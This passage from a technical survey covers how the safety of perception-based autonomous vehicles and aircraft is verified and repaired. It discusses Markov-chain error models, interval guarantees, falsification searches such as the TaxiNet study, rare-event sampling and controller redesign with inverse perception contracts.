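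### Turning error frequencies into a Markov chain

A run that exceeds a conformal bound may still be safe, but the method counts it as a failure. A *Markov chain* can instead model what happens after each error. It moves between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one for the taxiing aircraft.

They combined the five bands across the taxiway with three ranges of heading (left, straight and right, divided at about 12° either way). This gives 15 states, plus error states for leaving the taxiway and for turning more than 35°. For each true band or heading range, they counted how often the network gave each answer. The heading counts were:

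| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The model uses these percentages as the probabilities of each reading. The controller is a small table that maps the two readings to "left", "straight" or "right", and another table gives the next state.

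The probability that the aircraft breaks the heading limit in the first two steps is easy to compute by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. It turns right if the network reads "centre" and "left heading", which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if the network places it too far left and reads its heading as left or straight, which adds 0.010 for a total of 26.6%. The aircraft is now one band to the right and pointing right. The probability that the next readings cause another right turn, which breaks the heading limit, is 3.7%. The probability of breaking the limit by this route is therefore 26.6% × 3.7% = 0.98%. The corresponding route to the left adds almost nothing.

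Repeating the calculation with the published probabilities gives:

| Steps | Has exceeded the heading limit | Has left the taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 19% | 16% |

PRISM, a program for checking such probabilistic models, does this for 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the model uses only counts of the network's errors.

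An experimental aircraft that failed in a third of its runs after 20 steps would be useless, so these figures probably reflect the model more than the aircraft. The network's average heading error is 7.9°, but the model divides headings into ranges 23° wide. If the aircraft points 8° to the left, the model counts it as straight. If the network reads that heading as 13°, the model counts the reading as the wrong class and turns the aircraft by a whole range. Such errors do not necessarily make the result too high. The model also treats all positions within a 3.2 m band as the same, so it can miss danger near the edge of the taxiway.

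Păsăreanu and colleagues' result also depends on treating the position and heading readings as independent and on drawing new errors at every step. The second assumption can hide the danger of errors that persist, such as the 30 cm error in the earlier example.

The frequencies are also uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute a confidence interval for the final probability, but within two hours it could handle a horizon setting of at most 4. They had to leave out readings that never occurred in the data. For instance, the network never placed a far-left aircraft on the right in 398 images, but this is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. In the one case where FACT could finish both with and without such readings, including them made little difference.

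### Separate models for separate conditions

A single error table also averages over lighting. Watson and colleagues build one table for bright images and another for dark ones, and treat a run as a sequence of *scenarios*, each lasting 20 steps under one kind of light.

They summarise a scenario by a matrix A and a vector b. An entry of A gives the probability of moving from one safe state to another during the scenario, and an entry of b gives the probability of an error from each starting state. If the probabilities of the starting states form a row vector x, the error probability is x · b. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

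A = A₁A₂, b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The second formula adds the errors in the first scenario to those that occur in the second scenario after the aircraft has survived the first. Watson and colleagues can then use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to look for the worst permitted x.

The earlier results were 3% for forty bright steps and 55% for forty dark ones. When Watson and colleagues pooled the two sets of images, the result was 31%. The pooled model describes light that changes at random at every step, and its result is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

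The pooled figure is also a useful check on the first model, which gives about 59% for forty steps from a perfect start. Watson and colleagues count position and heading readings as pairs, so they don't assume the two are independent. This may explain much of the difference between the two figures, although the models may also differ in other ways.

If nobody knows the order of the scenarios, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the starting distribution with two properties. From any distribution that satisfies φ, each scenario leads to an error with a probability of at most ε, and the distribution of the surviving runs satisfies φ again. The set defined by φ is thus an inductive invariant for probability distributions. After k scenarios in any order, the error probability is at most

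1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For bright light alone, they proved this with ε = 1%, so the probability of an error over ten bright scenarios (200 steps) is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, the smallest ε they report is 30.6%. The bound is then 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five, which is too high to justify using the aircraft.

Watson and colleagues also modelled a small racing car that uses laser readings. Given a mostly good start, its worst-case probability of failure was 34% on four left turns and 7% on four right turns. They warn against taking the absolute figures from such coarse models too seriously. The comparison between left and right is more useful, because designers can use it to decide which turns to work on.

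### Intervals around the frequencies

Peper and colleagues address both the uncertain frequencies and the coarse states. They divide the states into tiles and sort the estimates into bins. For each tile, they replace the frequency of each estimate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. TaxiNet classified 38% of far-left images as being on the centre line, and that frequency would become a 95% interval from about 33% to 43%.

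A tile also contains many true states, and the same action may take them to different tiles. The model therefore allows several next tiles and gives them no probabilities. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*. A program such as PRISM computes the chance of a successful run under the worst probabilities inside the intervals and the worst next tiles. This chance, 1 − β, is a lower bound.

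If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the real system is one of the cases the program considered, so it succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β. The intervals themselves come from random data and contain the truth only with some confidence 1 − α. Together this gives a *nested guarantee*:

P over the data [ P over the runs (the run succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is about future runs, and the outer one is about whether the recorded data were misleading. Requiring higher confidence in the data widens the intervals, which lowers the success rate that PRISM can guarantee.

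The printed algorithm doesn't quite guarantee the outer probability. It divides α among the possible estimates in each tile, but not among the tiles. With α = 5%, the intervals hold with at least 95% confidence in each tile separately, but the guarantee requires them to hold in all tiles at once. Also dividing α by the number of tiles would fix this, but for the mountain car, with 1,008 tiles and 11 bins of estimation error, it would make the intervals roughly 1.6 times as wide. The algorithm also doesn't compute an interval for an estimate that never occurred in a tile. With 100 samples per tile, such an estimate could still have a true probability of a few per cent.

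In the first experiment, a simulated agent knows its own position but has a noisy estimate of the target's. It must come within 2 units of the target in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. With α = 5%, Peper and colleagues obtained a guaranteed minimum success rate of 69% from the usual start and 84% from a start near the target. Every simulated run in unchanged conditions succeeded, so the bound is very conservative.

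The guaranteed rate also depends heavily on tile size. In a separate test, it was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% with 0.75-unit tiles and 99.98% with 0.5-unit tiles. The 69% above also comes from 0.5-unit tiles, with the same confidence and property. Peper and colleagues don't explain why it is lower than 99.98%, but the two tests may have used a different start or noise level.

For the vision-based mountain car, Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed success rate of 99.91% from each of two starting states. In both, the car is already close to the goal and moving at or near top speed. With the benchmark's standard constants, it reaches the goal within four steps even if it pushes backwards at full force throughout. The network therefore could not have prevented success, so the result is not evidence that the car can climb the hill using its camera. They name scalability as the method's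 main limitation, especially for nonlinear systems like this one.

### Checking the model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues also check whether the intervals still hold in a new environment. They record estimates there and, for each tile, update a prior belief about how often estimates fall into each bin. The prior treats all combinations of frequencies as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary observation per bin. In their example, 11 of 28 estimates fall into a single bin out of 11. The raw frequency is 39%, but the imaginary observations lower the expected value to 12/39, or 31%, because the prior still has a large effect with so little data.

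They then draw many sets of frequencies from the updated belief. The share that lies inside the model's intervals is their confidence that the model is valid in that tile. The nested guarantee carries over to the new environment only if the model is valid in every tile, so even the lowest confidence among the tiles would be an optimistic estimate of the confidence that the guarantee carries over.

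The experiments use the median over the tiles instead. Peper and colleagues explain that tiles with few data points have very low confidence even when the rest of the model fits well, which makes the minimum a poor indicator. But the median is much weaker, because a median of 0.78 means only that half the tiles have a confidence of at least 0.78, and the others could have zero confidence. If glare ruins perception in a tenth of the tiles, the median may hardly change, even if every run must pass through one of them.

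The median separated every heavily altered environment from the original. It was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four sets of data from the original environment and zero for ten altered environments, in which the agent's success rate had dropped to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The alteration added a constant offset of at least 2.45 to the estimates, in a task whose target has a radius of 2. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they could not determine whether those environments lay outside the model. Engineers would also find smaller changes the hardest to notice without such a test.

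### What the probabilities range over

A statement such as "95% safe" is incomplete until one knows what is random in it.

| Probability | What is random | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal guarantee | The recorded runs and the new run, including starts and perception errors | Controller, conditions, length of the run |
| Error probability of a Markov chain | The readings at each step, and the start if it has a distribution | The measured frequencies, which the model treats as exact |
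| Inner probability of the nested guarantee | The new run | The environment and the true frequencies |
| Outer probability of the nested guarantee | The data behind the intervals | The environment |
| Confidence in a new environment | The unknown frequencies there, as a degree of belief | The new data and the model's intervals |

As in the braking benchmark, a system can have a high probability of success over random starts and still be certain to fail from some of them. The mountain car's starting positions are spread evenly over a range 0.1 units wide. If every run from a strip 0.005 units wide failed and all others succeeded, the success rate would be 95%. The reachability computation covers every start, but only for errors within the bounds, and the runs that exceed the bounds could all start in the same strip.

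The 3% figure for taxiing in bright light assumes that the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and the optimisation puts the other 10% wherever the risk is highest. Watson and colleagues also report a worst case of 21.5% for starts mostly at the far right, so at least one state has a risk that high. That 10% therefore contributes at least 2.15 of the 3 percentage points. The risk is at most about 1% for an aircraft that starts centred and straight, and more than twenty times as high for one that starts in the worst state.

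Engineers can make the claim more specific by dividing the starting states into cells and recording enough runs from each cell. Each cell then has its own 95% figure, but this is still an average over the starting states in that cell. A claim about one exact starting state needs repeated runs from that state.

The probability also applies to a single run. If a car takes 20 independent corners, each with a 95% guarantee of staying safe, the guarantee for all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

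A change in conditions breaks exchangeability, because runs in fog and runs in sunshine come from different distributions. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, notes that such guarantees hold only if the deployment and training environments coincide, and uses robust conformal prediction, which allows for a limited change. If engineers know that the change alters the probability of any event by at most three percentage points, a 98% bound from the old conditions is still at least a 95% bound in the new ones. The 98% bound takes 49 recorded runs, whereas a 95% bound without any change in conditions takes 19. But engineers rarely know the size of the change, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this kind for requiring exact knowledge of the possible shift.

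A new controller has a similar effect even if the weather stays the same, because it takes the vehicle to different states, where the network makes different errors. Regional bounds don't solve this problem, because a run's score is its largest error in the region. A controller that keeps the vehicle in a difficult region for twice as long gives the network twice as many chances to make a large error. Engineers who use a conformal bound to improve the controller therefore invalidate the bound and have to record new runs or account for the change.

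One way to account for the change of controller is to give more weight to recorded runs that are more likely under the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the quantities needed for this weighting are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data. The method in the paper on iterative policy updates instead limits how far an update can shift the distribution of runs and carries a probabilistic guarantee across the update.

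Markov models are easier to reuse with a new controller, because their errors are counted for each state rather than for each whole run. Peper and colleagues, for example, place the car in every tile and record estimates there without driving it. Engineers can then replace the controller in the model and recompute the result without new images. This works only if the images from a state look the same however the vehicle got there, and if the data cover the states the new controller visits. TaxiNet's error rates in the far-left band were estimated from 398 images, so the error probability would be much less certain for a controller that often takes the aircraft there than for one that keeps it near the centre line.

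## Searching for an execution that leaves the safe set

*Falsification* is the search for an execution that enters the unsafe set. It should accompany any attempt at a proof, because a single genuine violation refutes the safety claim and makes further work on the proof unnecessary. Falsification took the least computation of any step in the procedure Akinwande and colleagues used for emergency braking, and uniform random sampling found most of the failing runs. They recomputed each failing run in higher-precision arithmetic to rule out apparent collisions caused by rounding errors.

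The search only has to run the loop in a simulator, so it doesn't need bounds on the network's output, and a larger network just makes each run slower.

### Scoring how close a run came

If every run so far has been safe, a plain verdict of "safe" gives the search no hint about where to look next. A *robustness score* ρ measures the margin by which a run met the requirement. For the car that must stay within 2.0 m of the lane centre, it is the smallest value during the run of the margin used in the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation:

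ρ = min over t of (2.0 − |x(t)|).

The score is positive if the car stayed in the band and negative if it left. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, give rules for longer requirements. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the margins involved, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. Suppose an aircraft must get within 1.5 m of the centre line in 10 seconds and then stay there. Its score is

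ρ = max over s ≤ 10 of [ min over t ≥ s of (1.5 − |y(t)|) ].

If a requirement mixes metres and degrees, someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as a metre, and this choice affects which failures the search finds.

Falsification now means minimising ρ over starts in X₀ and conditions in E₀, looking for a value below zero. For the car described by a single equation, let perception errors be up to 1.6 m, and let each run have one constant error and one constant push from the wind. If a program draws the start, error and push uniformly, about one 20-step run in 540 leaves the band. A search that changes one value at a time and keeps the changes that lower ρ can reach a violation in four runs.

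| Run | Start | Perception error | Push per step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 2.00 m |
| 2 | 0 m | −0.8 m | 0 m | 1.21 m |
| 3 | 0 m | −1.6 m | 0 m | 0.42 m |
| 4 | 0 m | −1.6 m | 0.1 m | −0.08 m |

The same search can get stuck if it begins at x = 1.2 m. The car is then furthest out at the start of the run, so the score stays at 0.80 m as the error changes from 0 to −0.8 m. A search that takes only small steps finds no improvement in that direction, so it has no basis for continuing.

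Practical tools therefore combine local steps with wider exploration. Halton sampling spreads the tests evenly over the ranges without using the scores. Cross-entropy sampling draws a batch of tests, fits a new distribution to those with the lowest scores, and repeats. Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the next test where the predicted score is low or very uncertain. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) starts from near misses in safe runs and makes small changes to the scene at those moments, which often produced failures.

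### Scenic, VerifAI and the taxiing network

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that searches over meaningful quantities, such as the positions of cars or the time of day, because searching over individual pixels would mostly produce images no camera could take. Users can describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions. For example, a few lines can place one car 5 to 8 metres behind another and within half a metre of the middle of the lane. VerifAI picks the values, a simulator runs the loop, and a monitor computes the score, which can guide the next choice. VerifAI records violations in a table for later analysis. One such search exposed the weakness with cones and a broken-down car of the same colour, which led to a crash in the simulation.

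The most complete account of such a search is by Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Boeing gave a team at Berkeley its TaxiNet system without saying which images it had used for training, so the team did not know where to expect gaps. They varied six quantities:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre line | Up to 8 m either side |
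| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Heading | Up to 30° either side |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |

In more than 4,000 random runs of 30 seconds each, the aircraft met the requirement scored above in only 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were so common that random runs were enough to find them, and the team only had to explain them.

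The team plotted the score against each quantity. It was consistently poor in the dim light of early morning. It also dropped sharply for starts 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. Oddly, the aircraft also did badly on clear, bright afternoons but well at noon. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

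They then retrained the network on the same number of images, chosen in three different ways.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the ranges above | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton sampling of the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network rarely left the runway at the crossing but strayed several metres there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other two retrained networks. Adding failure cases to an existing training set did not work as well. When the team continued training the second network with 20% more images, all from the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Adding the same number of general images instead raised it to 85%. Even the best network failed in one run out of seven, which Fremont and colleagues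 call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

### Searching only where perception matters

Many simulated runs are wasted because their outcome doesn't depend on the network. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia avoid these runs by first simulating the system without the network, once with perception that is always right and once with perception that is always wrong. The starting conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second form the *region of uncertainty*. The researchers then look for misclassified images only in that region, and run the full system on the ones they find.

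In the emergency-braking example, a radar measures distances up to 30 m, and an image classifier warns of cars further away. The table shows the results for six starting states in the region of uncertainty. The score is the smallest distance to the obstacle. It can be well below zero because the simulation continues after a collision.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.6 m |
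| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.9 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.4 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.4 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.7 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.9 m |

The last three are harmless mistakes. In the second case, moving the obstacle sideways in the picture, to where the network recognised it, raised the score to 9.1 m. A second network failed to recognise a car 4.9 m away, but this made no difference because the system relies on radar at that range.

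The method assumes that the worst case is perception that is always wrong. This is reasonable here because the system brakes least when it never detects the obstacle. It would be a poor assumption for a system like Uber's in Tempe, where the harm came from switching between classes, and a search restricted this way could miss such failures.

### Working backward from the unsafe set

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) used the Hamilton–Jacobi method to map all the failures at once. The calculation requires the system's motion only at the points of a grid, so they placed a simulated aircraft at each of about a million combinations of position and heading, rendered the image there, and recorded the steering command the network produced. They then worked backward from the edge of the runway to find every starting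 position and heading from which the aircraft leaves it.

They repeated the calculation with perfect perception, so that any extra unsafe starting states could be attributed to the network. In one cluster of these states, about 110 m along the runway, the network mistook a marking at the side for the centre line and steered the aircraft towards it. The aircraft taxied correctly when the marking was covered with a patch of runway colour, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to detect. At 190 m, the aircraft did worse at night than in the morning, because the network could not detect the real centre line from the left edge.

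The whole analysis took 6.5 hours, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would take 67.5 days, at six seconds per run. They give the number of runs as about 10⁵, but 67.5 days fits the million points of their grid. The analysis has much less advantage over simulation for someone who only wants to find one failure. Random search found the marking problem once in 145 runs on average, which takes about 15 minutes.

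The map is approximate between grid points, so a predicted failure needs to be confirmed in simulation. The map also holds for only one runway at one time of day. For an indoor robot with five state variables instead of three, the calculation took 6.5 days. The results showed, among other things, that the robot would drive into a glass door because it could see the floor behind the glass.

### Failures too rare for random runs

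Random sampling is much less useful for a system that rarely fails. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck in simulation while another vehicle cut in front of it. They added random noise to the other vehicle's perceived position. None of the 2,000 random runs produced a collision.

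They then tried two guided methods. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second program by trial and error to choose the noise. The program earns more reward for likelier noise and loses reward if the run ends without a collision. After training, 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* repeatedly trains a generator of noise sequences on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples. It found only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they involved likelier noise and were more varied than the stress tester's, which tended to repeat a single pattern.

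By the researchers' measure, the noise in those nine collisions was about as likely as ordinary noise, which seems to conflict with the 2,000 safe runs. The conflict may arise because the measure depends on the size of the errors relative to their usual spread, not on their order or direction. Twenty moderate errors in the same direction therefore count as no less likely than twenty that mostly cancel, although random draws almost never produce errors that all point the same way.

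The 94.6% measures how well the search finds failures, not how often the truck would fail in real driving. The same is true of the 91% collision hit rate that Ghazal (2026) achieved in *Teach-to-Crash* by having language models write traffic scenarios for a simulator. *Importance sampling* can turn the results of a biased search into an estimate of the real failure rate. If a scene x has probability p(x) in reality and the search draws it with probability q(x), each failure in that scene is weighted by p(x)/q(x). Suppose dusk makes up 5% of driving but half of 1,000 test runs, and 20 dusk runs fail while every daytime run is safe. Each failure has weight 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the estimated failure rate is (20 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0.2%.

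Splitting and importance sampling can take far fewer runs than plain random simulation. A formula in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) implies that plain simulation needs about ten million runs to estimate a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. The paper's method splits the rare event into stages, such as getting close to the unsafe set and then entering it, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate importance-sampling estimates of probabilities as low as one in 100,000 on numerical test problems. But if the search never visits some region where the system fails, the estimate will be too low, and the results won't show the error.

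Some researchers now search for failures inside learned world models, which can replace a hand-built simulator. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found this way also occurred on real robots. But *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with reference simulators on robot-arm tasks, and the models did poorly. The tests used pairs of similar scenes between which a robot's success rate changed sharply. In one of the two simulators, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the change. A search inside such a model could easily miss the point at which a system starts to fail. *Where World Models Break* (2026) applies falsification to the world model itself, looking for valid starting states and actions after which its predictions go wrong.

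### Finding out what went wrong

A violation in a simulator may come from the vehicle, the simulator or a badly written requirement. Changing one thing at a time and rerunning the case usually narrows down the cause.

| Change | If the violation disappears, suspect |
|---|---|
| None: repeat the identical run several times | Timing or randomness in the software |
| Use shorter time steps or higher precision | The simulator's arithmetic or physics |
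| Give the controller the true state | Perception |
| Keep perception, but use the best possible actions | The controller |
| Remove one object, marking or shadow | The network's response to that feature |
| Repeat the case on a test track | The simulator's images or physics |

The third test on TaxiNet replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading. The aircraft then met the requirement in every case that had failed, so the network's estimation errors had caused the failures. If a violation remains even with perfect perception and the best actions, no controller could have avoided it from that initial state, and the initial set is too large.

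Planning can cause more unsafe runs than perception. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the track tests with a hesitating pedestrian in detail. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team chose two unsafe cases and five safe ones and ran them a total of 23 times on the track. Five of the eight track runs of the unsafe cases were unsafe, as was one of the 15 runs of the safe cases. The team attributed four of these six unsafe runs to planning, because the car kept switching between yielding and overtaking. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth was due to a perception failure, in which the software did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and it was the only run that ended in a collision.

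The requirement can also be flawed. In these tests, a run counted as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the car's centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, but its sides are only 0.95 m away, so a run counted as unsafe even if the pedestrian was standing 1.5 m from the door.

The last check is whether the case lies within the declared conditions, judged by what the simulator showed and not only by its settings. The TaxiNet team noticed that their simulator drew no rain at settings below about 25%, so a "light rain" failure there would have happened in dry weather. The behaviour of other road users also has to be plausible, because almost any car will crash if another driver is determined to hit it. *Dynasto* (2026) includes this requirement in the search by looking for failures that are varied and behaviourally plausible, not just numerous. A failure outside the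 declared conditions doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the conditions are too narrow to be useful.

Track tests take too much time and labor to run for every case. Setting up the pedestrian scenario took about eight people half a day, which left half a day for about 25 runs.

### What an empty search shows

Suppose n independent random runs are all safe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives

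p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n. For the truck's 2,000 safe runs, that limit is 0.15%. The guided searches did find collisions, which is consistent with this limit because collisions could be rarer still. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails, engineers would need about three million runs without a failure.

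Engineers can use the same formula to estimate how many random runs they need. The runway marking caused TaxiNet to make an error in about one random run in 145, so they would need around 435 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. After 100 runs, there is still a 50% chance that they have missed it.

Like the conformal guarantees, the limit applies only to the distribution that produced the runs, so tests between 6 am and 6 pm give no limit for an aircraft that taxis at night. The runs must also be independent. A guided search chooses each test based on the earlier ones, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply to it, even though it may have tested much more dangerous conditions. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, accept a controller when Bayesian optimisation finds no violation within a fixed number of attempts. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it doesn't quantify the remaining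 risk. Engineers can use a guided search to look for failures and then do separate random runs to bound the failure rate.

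## Repairing a system that fails the check

A failed proof doesn't always mean the system needs repair. If the proof failed only because the computed sets are too large, a tighter analysis may decide the question, as it did for the greyscale braking cells that the first method left undecided. But if a search finds a real violation, engineers have to change either the vehicle or the safety claim. They have five main options, which they can combine.

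| Change | Suits failures that | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permitted conditions | Occur only in conditions the vehicle can recognise and avoid | The vehicle is less useful |
| Retrain perception | Come from errors in known states or conditions | Errors may grow elsewhere |
| Make the controller more cautious | Come from errors of known size | Slower or rougher driving |
| Add a sensor | Come from things a camera can't show | Cost, and new ways to fail |
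| Add a run-time safeguard | Are rare or hard to list in advance | Needless interventions |

Narrowing the operating conditions is the only option that leaves the vehicle unchanged. The DaRePC algorithm did this automatically for the landing aircraft by excluding certain combinations of ambient light and sun angle. Such a limit helps only if the aircraft can measure both quantities and can still break off the approach safely when the light changes.

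Retraining can remove many failures but still leave too many to prove the system safe, as happened with TaxiNet. For systems too complex to verify fully, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time safeguards as a practical complement to design-time checks.

### Redesign from counterexamples

Ghosh and colleagues keep the perception module and redesign the controller around its errors. They begin with a simple model in which perception makes no errors, then repeat three steps:

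1. A program looks for controller settings that are safe with the simple model of perception.
2. The VerifAI toolkit searches the full simulator for runs in which those settings fail.
3. Another program groups the percepts from the failed runs into clusters of similar states. For each cluster it fits an upper and a lower limit on the percept, and adds these limits to the model.

The procedure succeeds when the search finds no more failures. It stops without a repair if no safe settings exist for the model, or if new failures no longer change the model.

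In the lane-keeping study, the steering command is a weighted sum of the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre. A compass and map supply the heading accurately, while perception estimates the distance from a camera image. The first weights were −0.5 for heading and −0.8 for distance. After 11 failed runs, the procedure arrived at −3.93 and −0.63, and the search found no further failures.

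The new weights help because they limit how far a wrong distance estimate can turn the car. If the estimate is stuck at 1 metre, the car keeps turning until the two terms cancel, which happens at 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 radians (92°) with the old weights and at 0.16 radians (9°) with the new ones. At the smaller angle the car takes much longer to leave the lane, which gives more time for the estimate to become accurate again.

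The braking controller in the second study uses the estimated distance to the traffic cones only when the estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise, the car slows to a moderate speed. With a threshold of 25 metres, the network sometimes placed cones within 25 metres when they were much further away, so the car braked hard and the car behind hit it. The procedure eventually lowered the threshold to 16.5 metres and set the moderate speed to 7.6 m/s. At the maximum braking of 2.5 m/s², a car needs 11.6 metres to stop from that speed, so it can ignore the less reliable long-range estimates and still have room to stop.

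The learned model assumes zero error in every state outside the clusters, so it is not an over-approximation. A controller can therefore be safe with the model and still fail in a state the search never visited. In the braking study, the first repair removed most of the failures, but the next search found failures in which the broken-down car was the same colour as the cones.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

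A perception contract M gives the permitted percepts for a known true state. A moving vehicle has the opposite problem, since it knows the percept z but not the state. An *inverse perception contract* gives the set of true states that could have produced the percept:

M⁻¹(z) = { x : z is in M(x) }.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small neural network to produce such sets for a real quadcopter landing on a pad. The quadcopter estimates the pad's position from a printed marker in its camera image. Most of the error in this estimate arises because the camera lags behind the system that tracks the quadcopter. From each estimate and the quadcopter's own state, the network computes an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad or were needlessly large.

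The quadcopter had to switch off its motors within 5 cm of the pad's position in each horizontal direction and no more than 5 cm above it. It landed if the ellipsoid was small enough. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed correctly in all ten runs, whereas a version that accepted its first measurement failed in nine of ten. With only ten runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A new measurement is also not guaranteed to be more accurate, so the quadcopter could keep measuring and never land.

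The ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements with the camera settings used in training. When Sun and colleagues increased the lag by enlarging the camera's image buffer from one frame to five, the miss rate rose to 11.05%. A change in a software setting can thus invalidate an inverse contract, even with the same camera and scene.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) have the controller act as if the vehicle were in the riskiest state in the set of states that could have produced the percept. For example, if a percept of 40 metres to the car ahead could come from any distance between 32 and 45 metres, the controller brakes as if the distance were 32 metres.

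The method needs an invariant I that the controller preserves with perfect perception. It also needs a ranking of states by risk with one special property: any action that keeps a riskier state inside I must also keep every less risky state inside I. The safety proof then takes four steps:

1. The vehicle is in some state x in I. If the percept conforms to the contract, x is in M⁻¹(z).
2. The riskiest state in both M⁻¹(z) and I is at least as risky as x.
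3. The controller's action for that riskiest state would keep it in I.
4. By the property of the ranking, the same action keeps x in I.

Following distance has the required property, at least if nobody is driving close behind, because braking that prevents a collision from 32 metres away also prevents one from 45. Steering generally lacks this property. Miao and colleagues give distance from the lane centre as an example of a risk ranking, but steering right helps a car at the left edge of the lane and pushes a car at the right edge out of it.

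If the controller acts on the riskiest state that matches the percept, the largest tolerable perception error for the one-equation car rises only from 1.5 m to about 1.58 m. With an error of 1.6 m, a car 1.59 m right of centre can produce a percept 1 cm left of centre. The riskiest matching state is then 1.61 m left of centre, so the controller moves the car 32 cm further right, and a 10 cm push from the wind takes it past the 2.0 m limit.

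Miao and colleagues tested the correction in a driving simulator. A car had to follow its lane and keep its distance from a car ahead, using one network to detect vehicles and another to detect lanes. They combined three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios, all of which were safe with perfect perception. The table shows the results by controller.

| Steering controller | Safe without correction | Safe with correction |
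|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (steers towards a point ahead) | 3 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Modified Stanley rule | 3 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Simplified kinematic rule | 3 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Total | 9 of 54 | 42 of 54 |

The correction recovered 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios, or 73%. The team chose five kinds of bad weather, and every uncorrected run in them failed, so this figure is not an estimate of safety on ordinary roads.

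The team attributes the 12 remaining failures to contracts that did not contain the true state. They learned the inverse contract from about 5,000 pairs of states and percepts, and it contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data, while the proof requires 100%. But nine of the 12 failures involved the pure pursuit controller, and the kinematic rule was safe on the same roads in the same weather. The controller probably matters because it affects which states the car visits and how far a bad percept takes it off course.

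The correction slowed the car only slightly. The corrected runs that were safe took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, and at most 5.2% longer. Even in clear weather, where the car was safe without it, the correction added between 1.0% and 4.6% to the run time.

### A margin for measurement error

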